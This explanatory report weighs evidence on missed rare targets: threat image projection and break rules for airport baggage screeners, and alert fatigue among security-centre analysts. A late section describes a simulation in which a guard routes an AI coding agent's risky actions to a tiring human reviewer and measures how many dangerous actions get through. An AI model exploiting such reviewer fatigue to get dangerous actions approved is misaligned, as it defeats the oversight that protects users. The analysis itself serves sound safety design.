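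The extra practice with the T did not help reviewers find the O, and it also made the O rarer. Adding test threats of one kind lowers the share of images that contain any other kind. In the control block, each letter appeared in 15 of 150 images, or 10%. When all 50 test images contained a T, the O still appeared 15 times, but among 200 images, so its prevalence fell to 7.5%.

A third experiment, with eye tracking, helps to explain the result. The 32 participants searched 24 letters at a time, and one target made up 80% of the tests. With the tests, participants looked first at letters that resembled the frequently tested target, but they did not examine more letters before giving up (an average of 16.8, compared with 16.5 without the tests). The share of targets they missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, mainly because they found more of the frequently tested kind. A TIP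 library full of guns might similarly draw a screener's eyes to gun-like shapes and do little to help them detect bombs.

The experiment was close to a worst case, however, because Becker and colleagues chose letters with no features in common. Participants in the 2007 burst study looked for guns and knives, and they improved even though the weapons in the burst did not appear in the rest of the test. People can also search for a category, so a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might make them more alert to weapons in general. Becker and colleagues suggest this but leave it to future experiments.

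Airport data give some support to the idea that screeners learn categories. A library of about 1,000 images with four views of each item holds about 250 items, so at a TIP rate of 2.9% a particular item appears in roughly one bag in 8,600. Screeners still catch nearly nine in ten projected threats, which would be unlikely if they needed regular tests on each object. They can recognise a pistol they have not seen for months because they see other pistols. Improvised bombs, the threat for which the test matters most, are harder to place in a familiar category.

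Even if projected threats look real, practice with them may not help screeners find real threats. For the FAA, Monichetti and Snyder (2000) planned to compare screeners' performance on real and projected threat images (*Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image*). Equal performance would show that the two are about equally easy to find, but not that practice with one helps screeners find the other.

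*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested inserting known cases into breast screening and found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people read the images. The result doesn't show whether inserting cases is better than doing nothing, but a clinic that already has two readers would have little reason to switch.

### What feedback teaches a screener

TIP gives screeners feedback, which people searching for rare real threats almost never get. In the laboratory, however, feedback can make the prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifted the threshold by about one standard deviation more in experiments where people learned after each trial whether they were right. In some studies of road hazards and blood cells, rarity raised the threshold only when participants received feedback. The likely reason is that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms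 that "no" was correct, which teaches people to expect "no".

Wolfe's bursts avoided this problem by giving feedback only while targets were frequent, so participants overestimated how common targets were. With TIP, a screener who passes a bag and sees no error message learns that it held no projected threat, which is true of about 97 bags in 100 at a projection rate of 2.9%. TIP might therefore also teach screeners that threats, or at least test threats, are uncommon. But airport screeners already know that bombs are rare, so on balance TIP probably still raises their expectation of seeing a threat.

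In a fourth experiment with 81 participants, Becker and colleagues separated the effect of feedback from that of the extra targets. The hit rate for the frequently tested letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9% across both groups, and the group without feedback improved too. Feedback seems to have helped mainly with the letter that appeared in only 20% of the tests. The researchers recommend keeping feedback, partly because an unnoticed test threat cannot change anyone's expectations.

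Schwaninger worried that screeners would assume a bag was safe once the system reported that it did not project a threat image. None of the experiments tested this, because Becker and colleagues never told participants that an object they had reported was not a test. Staff must still check the bag, but they may do so half-heartedly. Covert tests could measure this if auditors recorded separately whether the screener raised the alarm and whether the search then found the item.

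### Whether a rate of 2% to 4% is enough

Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of images. Researchers observe the prevalence effect in these conditions, so threats at a checkpoint with TIP are still rare by laboratory standards. But airports are choosing between a rate like this and the near-zero rate they would have without TIP, not between 3% and 50%. Very few experiments have tested rates close to zero.

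The best evidence on extremely rare targets comes from the smartphone game Airport Scanner, in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches and found a logarithmic relationship between how often an item appeared and how often players spotted it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Part of the gap may come from lack of practice, since players who had hardly ever seen an item may not have known well what it looked like.

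If the logarithmic pattern holds at checkpoints, TIP could help a lot even at a low rate. Suppose that one bag in a million contains a real bomb. Raising the prevalence to 2.9% multiplies it by 29,000, and raising it further to 50% multiplies it by only 17. Caruso and colleagues' results suggest a much smaller benefit. They found a roughly linear relationship, in which each percentage point of prevalence moved the threshold by 0.054. At that rate, 2.9 points would move it by about 0.16, less than a tenth of the average effect. They tested no conditions below 1%, so the linear relationship may not apply there. The game covers that range, but its players were not trained screeners and no one's safety depended on them.

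The answer also depends on what screeners count as one kind of threat. If an airport divides a 2.9% rate evenly among guns, knives, bombs and everything else, each category appears in about 0.7% of bags, below the level at which the game's players did well. If bombs are the main concern, the airport has good reason to project more of them than an even split would give.

### Evidence from working checkpoints

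Limited field evidence supports threat image projection (TIP). Becker and colleagues cite work by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted TIP compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said that TIP made the job more engaging. Becker and colleagues give no figures, and they do not say whether the threats were real objects or images, or how similar the airports were. If screeners had improved only at detecting projected images, the comparison would be weak evidence that TIP helps them find real weapons.

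No published trial appears to compare how many real items get through checkpoints with and without TIP, partly because US rules restrict the release of TIP performance data. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, tested how expectations and threat rates affect working officers as part of the research programme for which Speed and colleagues designed their experiment. Sandia's *Airport security officers at TSA gaining insight from Sandia human behavior studies* reports that airports would probably adopt some of the resulting measures, but Speed could not reveal the details.

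A security system that uses Threat Image Projection (TIP) can evidently still miss nearly every physical item in a test. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs security at US airports, and its page *Threat Image Projection*, archived in 2009, describes the software as part of officers' daily work. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that undercover investigators in 2015 got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

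The 96% miss rate probably comes from tests of body scanners rather than of people looking at X-rays. The DHS Office of Inspector General, which carried out the tests, said it aimed to judge body scanners, their detection software and how well officers resolved alarms. Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening* also links the high failure rates to body scanners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the ABC News report for baggage screeners' miss rates of up to 95%, but this is probably a misreading. TIP trains officers to read images of bags, so it could not have prevented a failure at a body scanner. At the European airport where auditors tested the X-ray position itself, screeners caught 79% of the items.

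John Roth, then the inspector general, told Congress that the tests covered the checkpoint as a whole. Roth (2015) reported failures of technology, procedure and people, with consistent results at eight airports, even though the auditors had no special training. The results are alarming as a measure of security, but they can't be used to judge TIP because each checkpoint's result mixed several causes and the tests included no comparison group of similar checkpoints without the software.

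Later tests have not filled the gap:

- In 2017, Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported failures in more than half of tests. An unnamed source said that 80% was "in the ballpark". The public summary by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) gives no rate, but it names weaknesses in officers' performance, equipment and procedures.
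- In 2022, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) found the same three kinds of weakness in checked-baggage screening, again without publishing a rate.
- In 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* described another classified audit that had raised serious concerns about checkpoints.

These reports do not show whether screening has improved since 2015. The inspectors tested different things each time, and the only figure for 2017 comes from a remark by an anonymous source.

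If screeners caught 75% of real items without TIP and 80% with it, a proper trial would need about 1,100 covert tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Auditors at the European airport took four years to carry out about 1,100 tests in total. Many countries also require TIP, so regulators would have to let some checkpoints switch it off.

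## The 20-minute limit on X-ray screening

Airports use projected threats to keep X-ray screeners alert, and in Europe they must also limit how long screeners work without a break from the images. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then spend at least 10 minutes without looking at any. The same limit covers checked baggage and cargo. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) changed other parts of the regulation but not this limit.

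The word "normally" allows for exceptions, and the limit applies only while images arrive without interruption. The limit also doesn't depend on volume, so a screener who examines 60 bags in 20 minutes has to stop at the same point as one who examines 200.

Screeners can do other work during their breaks from the screen. They usually work in teams and rotate through the positions at a checkpoint. After a turn at the X-ray, a screener may help passengers load trays, watch the metal detector or body scanner, or search bags by hand. US officers rotate through six duties. Speed and colleagues describe 30-minute turns at the X-ray, with about an hour of other work in between.

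### A limit borrowed from vigilance research

Nobody seems to have documented where either limit came from. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, believes that European regulators relied on laboratory studies of vigilance, but the evidence is a 2019 conversation with an airport security expert. Speed and colleagues found that people in the US who were asked about the 30-minute limit also often cited the vigilance literature. The explanation is plausible, since detection in those studies often falls after 15 to 20 minutes.

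Bag screening differs from those tasks in other ways besides how long the signal stays in view. Screeners must decide about every image, and they regularly find something, even if it is only a bottle of water. At a checkpoint they also have brief interruptions, when they ask a colleague for advice or wait for passengers to clear the belt.

People who search baggage for a long time tend to get faster and raise fewer alarms, both correct and false, whereas people in a typical vigilance experiment get slower, miss more signals and raise more false alarms. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, Ghylin, Drury and colleagues had certified screeners examine X-ray images for four hours or until they had seen 1,000. Hits and false alarms both fell between the first hour and the fourth, while sensitivity stayed the same. Because the researchers compared whole hours, their results cannot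 show whether performance changes at 20 minutes.

Rubinstein (2020) explained this pattern as a way of saving effort. As a session goes on, people spend less time on each image and therefore report fewer targets. If this is right, a long session gradually turns into rubber-stamping, because the screener still decides on every bag but examines each one less before approving it.

### The first tests on screeners

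Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, used TIP records from an airport where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. Time alone had no clear effect on the hit rate, but it mattered when screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute. According to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, the hit rate at this pace fell from 94% to 92% in the first 20 minutes and to 87% in the next ten. This is probably the best evidence for the 20-minute limit, at least for busy periods.

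Meuter and Lacherez's study is weaker evidence for a limit of 5.4 images a minute. That figure was the median, which they used to divide the sessions into a busier half and a quieter half. A different airport would have had a different median, and the decline might begin at four images a minute, or at eight.

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested 71 professional screeners on an hour of screening in the laboratory. Each screener did the test twice, once with threats in one bag in eight and once with threats in half. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked straight through. Neither group got worse at telling threats from harmless bags. The breaks made no difference to hits or false alarms, but screeners without them reported more distress.

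After the first 20 minutes, false alarms fell when one bag in eight contained a threat and rose when half the bags did. The screeners' threshold then stayed steady. The researchers think the screeners were adjusting to how often threats appeared, even though the screeners had been told the rate beforehand. A drop in alarms early in a session is therefore not necessarily a sign of fatigue.

The laboratory result is limited because real threats are far rarer than one bag in eight, a miss in the laboratory harms nobody, and the participants did not have to repeat the task the next day.

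Sandia's two-hour study of US officers had 187 participants, but the 2015 presentation by Speed and colleagues includes no detection results. The study therefore adds little public evidence about whether two hours is too long.

The officers worked at very different speeds. They examined 467 bags on average, or one every 15 seconds, but individual totals ranged from 85 to 1,000. At those rates, the slowest officer would examine about 14 bags in a 20-minute session and the fastest about 167.

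### Four months of longer sessions

The field study by Buser and colleagues tested longer sessions at a working airport. The national aviation authorities allowed it on condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped at once if security was at risk. The researchers randomly assigned the checkpoint's roughly 50 regular screeners to two groups, then analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. Of these, 22 could screen for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 kept to the usual 20. Both groups worked in a quiet room near the checkpoint, and TIP measured how many threats they caught. The study ran for 18 weeks and covered 436,512 images.

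Screeners with the longer limit caught 85.5% of projected threats, compared with 85.7% for the other group. The two groups also spent about the same time on each image and sent a similar share of bags to be searched. However, the comparison has a margin of error of more than four percentage points because there were so few screeners and they differed so much. It could have missed a decline large enough to matter to an airport.

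The researchers also looked at how the hit rate changed during the longer sessions. The table shows what their coefficients imply for a typical screener around midday. "Low" and "high" load are one standard deviation below and above the average number of images a minute. "Early" and "late" are one standard deviation before and after the average time into a session.

| Task load | Hit rate early in the session | Hit rate late in the session |
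|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 81% |

The results text gives the interaction between time and load as +0.140, which would mean that the hit rate rose with time at high load. This looks like a misprint, because the odds ratio in the results table is 0.869, which corresponds to −0.140 and matches the graph and the researchers' conclusions.

Buser and colleagues describe the hit rate as stable at low and average load. The drop of nearly two points at average load was not statistically significant, but the data do not rule out a small decline. At every load level, screeners worked faster and sent fewer bags to be searched as the session went on. At high load, this lowered the hit rate.

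The group with the longer limit examined about seven images a minute on average. Meuter and Lacherez would have counted that as a high load, but the hit rate remained reasonably good. The quiet room may have helped, or the bags may have been easier to screen. An airport should not adopt 5.4 images a minute as a safe limit without testing it on its own screeners.

The study is also better evidence about 35 minutes than about 60, because screeners could stop whenever they felt tired and their sessions averaged only 34.7 minutes. Most early stops were due to outside circumstances rather than tiredness. Screeners gave a reason for stopping early in 436 sessions, and they stopped by choice in only 129 of these. But because tired screeners could leave, the later minutes probably looked better than they would in a compulsory hour. In a survey afterwards, 15 of the screeners put the ideal session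 at about 32 minutes on average and said that screening became difficult after about 39.

Performance did not deteriorate over the four months, which is long enough for the novelty to wear off. The hit rate in the long-session group rose during the study, and screeners who chose to stop early did not stop sooner as the weeks passed. The researchers suggest considering a limit of 30 to 40 minutes, first in remote rooms at other airports and then at checkpoints.

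### Remote rooms and busy checkpoints

It is harder to concentrate at a checkpoint than in a quiet room. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, compared screening at a checkpoint and in a remote room at a European airport where the same screeners worked in both. They analysed 642,035 TIP images that 1,482 screeners examined over two years. Noise averaged 65 decibels at the checkpoint and 32 in the remote room.

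The hit rate was 1.14 percentage points higher in the remote room. Screeners at the checkpoint missed about 13% of projected threats, so this is roughly one fewer miss for every 11 or 12 at the checkpoint. Remote screeners may have concentrated better without the noise, or been more willing to raise an alarm because they could not see passengers waiting. The researchers could not tell which because they had no false alarm rate.

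The hit rate fell slightly during sessions of up to 25 minutes in both places, even the quiet one, and it fell faster when the load was high. With so many images, the researchers could detect far smaller changes than was possible in the four-month study. Their coefficients imply that the hit rate dropped by about 0.6 points from early to late in a session at average load, and by about 0.8 points at high load.

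### Whether load matters more than time

Time alone appears to do little harm in sessions of 30 to 40 minutes at a moderate pace. Meuter and Lacherez found that performance fell only in the busier sessions, as did Buser and colleagues in their field study, and the laboratory screeners worked for an hour without getting worse. These findings may not, however, justify replacing the time limit with a limit on load.

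But load alone does not do much harm either. In Latscha and colleagues' data, the hit rate differed by only about 0.4 points between screeners' quiet and busy days, slightly less than the effect of time within a session. The researchers may have underestimated the effect of load, because they had only a daily average, which hides the difference between a rush at 6 a.m. and a quiet afternoon. In the four-month study, high load made hardly any difference early in a session. Performance fell when screeners worked fast for a long time, and an airport could reduce that effect by shortening either the rush or the session.

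The researchers also measured load by the number of images that screeners got through, not the number waiting for them, so a high count can mean either that many bags were arriving or that the screener was rushing. If some screeners rush by habit and miss threats as a result, slowing the belt would not necessarily make them more careful. None of these studies assigned screeners' loads at random, so they cannot show how much a cap would improve detection.

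Even if the whole effect were due to load, a cap would raise the hit rate only slightly at the airport in the four-month study, because only 15% of images came at high load. The table suggests that high load lowered the hit rate by about four points late in a session. Avoiding that loss on 15% of images would raise the overall hit rate by about 0.6 points.

The individual screener matters far more than the length of the session or the number of bags. Latscha and colleagues' model implies that a screener one standard deviation above average catches about 92% of projected threats, compared with about 80% for a screener one standard deviation below. Better selection and training could therefore improve detection more than any change to session length or bag count.

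### Capping minutes or capping bags

At 5.4 images a minute, a 20-minute session contains 108 bags. An airport could give screeners a break after 108 bags instead of after 20 minutes. Someone working at the average speed in Sandia's study would then stay for 28 minutes, and someone who examined ten bags a minute would leave after 11. This matches breaks to the amount of work done, but it also lets screeners get a break sooner by approving bags faster.

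Limiting the rate avoids that incentive but makes queues longer. Suppose bags arrive at eight a minute and the one screener on duty may examine only 5.4. The backlog grows by 2.6 bags a minute and reaches 52 after 20 minutes, so a bag arriving then will wait nearly ten minutes. If the screener can see the queue, the cap may also create the pressure it was meant to relieve. Latscha and colleagues cite field research in which screeners worked faster when lines were long.

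A time limit requires more staff but does not hold up the line, because another screener takes over at once. An X-ray position that runs continuously needs 1.5 people if screeners spend 10 minutes away after every 20 at the screen, and 1.25 if they spend 10 minutes away after every 40. An airport with 20 such positions would need 30 people with 20-minute sessions and 25 with 40-minute sessions. Longer sessions save less staff where screeners spend the 10 minutes on other checkpoint work that somebody has to do anyway. They save more where screeners lose time walking to and from a remote room, which is one reason airports with such rooms want them.

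The table compares the options for four lanes that each receive eight bags a minute. In a pool, the X-ray machines send their images to a shared queue, and any free screener takes the next one.

| Arrangement | Images a minute for each screener | Screeners at the screens | Staff needed with 20-minute turns | Staff needed with 40-minute turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screener per lane, no rate cap | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
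| Two screeners per lane, to stay under 5.4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Shared pool, to stay under 5.4 | 5.3 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |

Pooling makes a rate cap much cheaper because the airport does not have to double the staff in every lane. But even if regulators allowed 40-minute turns in exchange for the cap, the pool would need 7.5 people at peak times, compared with six under the present rule. The extra staff would be hard to justify for a gain of perhaps half a point in the hit rate, unless the airport's screeners regularly worked at high load.

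Software may offer a cheaper way to cut the load. In April 2026, the airport scanner maker Smiths Detection (2026) announced European certification for a system that detects prohibited items automatically. The company says this clears the way for alarm-only screening, in which people look only at the images the software flags. If it flagged one bag in four, a lane with eight bags a minute would send a screener only two images a minute. There might then be so many gaps between images that the 20-minute limit no longer applied.

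Screeners' work would also change from searching every bag to judging the software's alarms, and they would have no chance to catch a threat the software had missed. The studies of the 20-minute limit tested people who did the searching themselves, so airports would need new evidence on how long someone can review alarms well. A task force at the European Civil Aviation Conference is working on alarm-only operation and on how to use TIP with detection software, according to ECAC (2026).

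### What rotation does apart from detection

Rotation may be worth keeping for the screeners' sake, even if a longer turn at the screen does not reduce the hit rate. The laboratory participants who worked for an hour without a break reported more distress than those who had breaks. In the four-month study, the long-session group reported no more distress than the others and felt more engaged. One likely reason is that they could stop when they wanted to. They may also have enjoyed being away from the checkpoint, or taking part in research. A longer limit with a right to stop therefore has better support than a longer compulsory session.

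Rotation might also help screeners cope with unsocial hours. In *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues studied 1,437 screeners who rotated after sessions of about 20 minutes. False alarms were slightly more common on night and early morning shifts than on standard morning shifts, but the hit rate did not differ significantly. Since all the screeners rotated, the study cannot show how they would have performed at night with longer sessions.

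The effect of rotation on skill is less clear. It keeps everyone in practice at every position, which makes it easier to cover for absent colleagues. A screener who has just searched bags by hand has also seen what some suspicious shapes turned out to be, though none of these studies measured whether this helps at the X-ray. But each person gets less practice at reading images, and the weakest screeners take their turn at the X-ray along with the best.

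Speed and colleagues wanted their results to inform a decision on whether US officers should specialise. The differences between screeners suggest that specialisation could help. Based on Latscha and colleagues' figures, the hit rate on projected threats would rise by about four points if an airport could perfectly identify the better half of its screeners and have only them read images. In practice the gain would be smaller, because TIP scores are an imperfect guide to ability. Those screeners would also have to spend about twice as much of their day at the screen, which none of the published studies tested. The other screeners would lose practice and be less able to replace them when the airport was short of staff.

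## Alert queues in security operations centres

Analysts in a security operations centre watch an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. Under heavy load, they may rubber-stamp some alerts by closing them without examining them, and never open others at all. Airport screeners have to decide about every bag because a passenger is waiting for it, but an alert can sit in the queue until everyone forgets about it. A limit on each analyst's workload may therefore reduce rubber-stamping simply by leaving more alerts unopened.

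### From alert to decision

Security software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, such as a known virus or an unusual connection. A central system collects the alerts and groups related ones. An analyst then reads the logs, finds out whose machine is involved and what it normally does, and either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it to a senior colleague. Companies that monitor other firms' networks escalate to the customer.

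Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. The interviews showed how much analysts' decisions about alerts depend on local knowledge. At one centre, analysts investigated a surge of strange network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

Incentives also affect how carefully analysts review alerts. Some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick decisions. Analysts who work for outside customers may instead escalate almost anything doubtful, because they fear fines or looking incompetent. They may examine alerts no more carefully than an analyst who closes everything.

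The usual statistics do not show the difference. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners for the training organisation SANS, the measure centres reported most often was the number of incidents they handled, which has ranked first for ten years.

### How many alerts, and how many are false

The "99%" in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one analyst's estimate of the share of alerts that are false positives. In their survey, 14 of the 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently raised false alerts, and two disagreed. The interviewees attributed most of these to "benign triggers", where the software detects what it was designed to detect but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One customer sold drop tables, a type of furniture, and every sale set off a warning of a database attack, because "drop table" is also a database command.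 The analysts could not switch off the rule, because it might also detect a real attack.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) traces this observation to work by Axelsson. Suppose 10 of a million events are malicious, and the detector flags 99% of the malicious events and 0.1% of the rest. It will raise about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so about 99% of the queue will be false.

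*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that one security operations centre received between 2018 and 2022, or roughly 79,000 a day.

Most recent surveys come from companies that sell security software, and their results vary widely:

- The Ponemon Institute's 2026 survey for the software company Crogl found an average of 4,330 alerts a day and seven staff to deal with them, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). They investigated 37%.
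- Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) reports a survey of 300 security professionals, who estimated that 46% of alerts were false and that 42% went uninvestigated.
- Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* gives a figure of 63% unaddressed, from a survey of 1,450 professionals by the security company Vectra AI.
- In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, the median organisation received only about 100 alerts a day, while the largest ones pulled the mean up to nearly 1,000.

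Respondents reported these figures themselves, and organisations may count alerts differently. On the Ponemon averages, if all seven people worked an eight-hour day and did nothing else, each would investigate about 229 alerts, at just over two minutes per alert. Prophet Security's respondents put a thorough investigation at a median of about 45 minutes. Many alerts need far less time, but an average of two minutes would leave little room for an examination that could change the decision. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a sponsored paper, calculates that a centre with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each.

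In Crowley's survey, 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Crowley warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". In Prophet Security's survey, 72% of teams already using AI said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. In a survey reported in Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026), 98% of 500 professionals said AI reduced alert fatigue, the tendency to miss real attacks after dealing with too many false alerts. Techzine reports that alert fatigue persists despite AI. None of these surveys' answers measures a hit rate, and an analyst could feel less tired while approving more of the AI's mistakes.

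### How well analysts judge real alerts

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 analysts at a European centre on six of the centre's past cases, two of them real threats and four false alarms. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools. They could not use AI, which the centre did not normally use either.

The 12 participants decided correctly 83% of the time. Nine recognised one real threat and ten recognised the other, a hit rate of 79%. They mistook a false alarm for a real threat in only 5 of 48 decisions, so they were not guessing.

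The analysts gave a correct reason for only 22 of their 60 correct decisions. Some repeated the name of the alert or wrote that the security software had recognised the file as malicious, which would be true of any such alert. One analyst finished in 18 minutes and felt very confident, but had not looked at the details of the alerts. Several said that information was missing when nearly all of it was in the logs or the database of company equipment.

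A poor explanation does not prove that someone rubber-stamped the alert. Experienced people often recognise a pattern before they can describe it, and these analysts had to write quickly. But an analyst who dismisses alerts because similar ones were usually harmless may do well until an attack resembles ordinary activity.

The study covered one centre, did not vary the workload and used a far higher share of real threats than a normal queue contains. A footnote describes one of the four false alarms as a real threat, contrary to the rest of the paper. If the footnote is right, the analysts did worse than the figures suggest.

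### Dismissed alerts in the 3CX compromise

Analysts can also dismiss a true alert for reasons that seem good. In 2023, attackers got malicious code into official updates of a desktop phone app made by 3CX, a company with more than 600,000 business customers. On 22 March, SentinelOne (2023) saw a spike in how often its security software detected the app. The software quarantined the installers by default.

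Customers asked on 3CX's forum about the warnings. The moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and told customers to contact that company about them, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*. The security company CrowdStrike reported malicious activity on 29 March, and 3CX confirmed the compromise the next day.

Fortinet reports that by then many organisations had decided the alerts were false and had set exceptions for the app. ReversingLabs adds that some companies managing security for other firms did the same. An exception stops the software from blocking or reporting something, so one mistaken decision could also suppress later warnings.

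Palo Alto Networks' security software blocked the 3CX app, which came from a known supplier. The company's *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) quotes a customer whose call centre could not make or receive calls for a day as a result. Some customers overrode the block. Palo Alto Networks is promoting its own product here, but it also admits that its researchers needed almost a day to work out what the software had detected.

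The number of alerts does not appear as a cause in any of these accounts, so the case is weak evidence about alert fatigue. Some customers did investigate, but they asked the supplier, which did not yet know that its software was compromised. A lower workload might not have led them to a different answer. Exceptions that expired after a day or two would at least have brought the alert back for review.

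### Raising the threshold and ranking alerts

The simplest way to shorten the queue is to show analysts only the more suspicious alerts. Risk-based alerting does this by considering alerts together. A program crash, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one computer in a day could indicate an attack.

Several centres say risk-based alerting works well, including one that reported 80% fewer alerts. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method systematically on eight datasets from one company network and four test environments. In the company dataset, a single security tool had produced 15,060 alerts in a week. The researchers scored each alert on its severity, the number and variety of alerts around it, how rare its type was and whether it recurred at regular intervals.

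On average, the combined score ranked a random true alert above a random false one with probability 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone and 0.5 for chance. The table shows roughly what those averages imply if true alerts are rare and the scores of true and false alerts follow normal curves with the same spread.

| Share of alerts reviewed, from the top | True alerts seen with no ranking | Ranked by severity | Ranked by combined score |
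|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 76% |
| 25% | 25% | 56% | 91% |
| 37% | 37% | 69% | 95% |

A centre that can review only a quarter of its alerts would therefore gain a great deal from better ranking. However, the researchers tested only the ranking. They assumed every alert takes the same time to review and did not measure whether analysts examine a shorter queue more carefully. Results also varied between datasets, so a centre would have to check the method on its own alerts.

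Filters can also become too strict over time. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that exclusions meant to suppress false positives accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. Each exclusion may have been sensible when added, but together they can hide a growing share of activity from analysts.

### Rotation and test alerts

Rotation and test alerts are sensible recommendations, but the best measurements of them come from airports. A centre could rotate analysts between the queue and threat hunting, the search for attackers that the software has not flagged. Crowley found that people stayed in these jobs mainly for meaningful work and career progression, so rotation may help to keep experienced staff. This does not show that rotation helps analysts detect more attacks, and the airport studies found clearer benefits for screeners' comfort than for their hit rates.

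About 94% of centres in Crowley's survey run exercises in which colleagues or contractors play the attackers. Like covert tests at airports, these exercises test the whole defence but happen too rarely to grade individual analysts. Inserting test alerts into the ordinary queue would give more data. A centre could adapt past alerts with known answers, much as Moosmann and colleagues did for their exercise.

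Test alerts would be harder to fake than an X-ray image of a gun in a suitcase, because a screener needs only the image, while an analyst checks an alert against other records. If the logs contain no trace of the supposed attack, a careful analyst will correctly close the test alert, and a careless one may escalate it. The tests would also take a lot of time. The European airport that Buser and colleagues studied needed 93 test images per screener for a moderately reliable score. At 45 minutes each, 93 test alerts would take an analyst about 70 hours.

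### A model of reviewers who tire

Security teams can also cap the number of alerts each analyst reviews. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show why sending a reviewer fewer actions might be safer. In the example, a program called a guard scores an AI coding agent's actions for risk, allows the low-scoring ones and sends the rest to a person. Turan considers the approach relevant to security alerts as well.

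The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on how many reviews the person has already done:

*r*(*l*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*))

Here *l* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one. After 45 reviews, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. It reaches its minimum of 0.2 after 65 reviews.

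Turan ran the model on 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous. When the guard sent everything to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. The best result came from sending 64% of the actions, or 80 of the 125, which let 42% through. The formula shows where the difference comes from:

| Position in the queue | Average reliability | Reviews if all 125 are sent | Reviews if 80 are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
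| 1–25 | 100% | 25 | 25 |
| 26–65 | 59% | 40 | 40 |
| 66 onwards | 20% | 60 | 15 |
| Whole queue | | 125 (average reliability 48%) | 80 (average reliability 65%) |

When the reviewer sees everything, nearly half the reviews happen at the lowest reliability. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, about 52% would get past the reviewer. Turan's figure of 57% is probably higher because more of the dangerous actions come late in the dataset. With 80 actions to review and an even spread, the reviewer would miss about 35% of the dangerous ones. The total share that gets through is higher, at 42%, mainly because the guard also allows some dangerous actions without review.

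A reviewer with a capacity of 50 does better. The best share to send rises to 72%. At that share, 22% of dangerous actions get through, compared with 39% when the guard sends everything.

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulation had no human participants and used 125 coding-agent actions, which one author labelled and deliberately weighted towards hard cases. The simulated reviewer starts out unrealistically perfect. It also never recovers from fatigue, so the model cannot show how much a break or a change of duties would help. The assumed decline is also far steeper than the few percentage points that airport screeners lost under high load.

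Turan makes clear that the idea is older. Zhang and colleagues' FALCON (2026) decides which cases to hand to a person whose accuracy changes with fatigue. Alves and colleagues' DeCCaF (2024) distributes cases among several experts with limited capacity and accounts for the fact that some errors are worse than others, but it treats each expert's accuracy as fixed.

### What a cap leaves out

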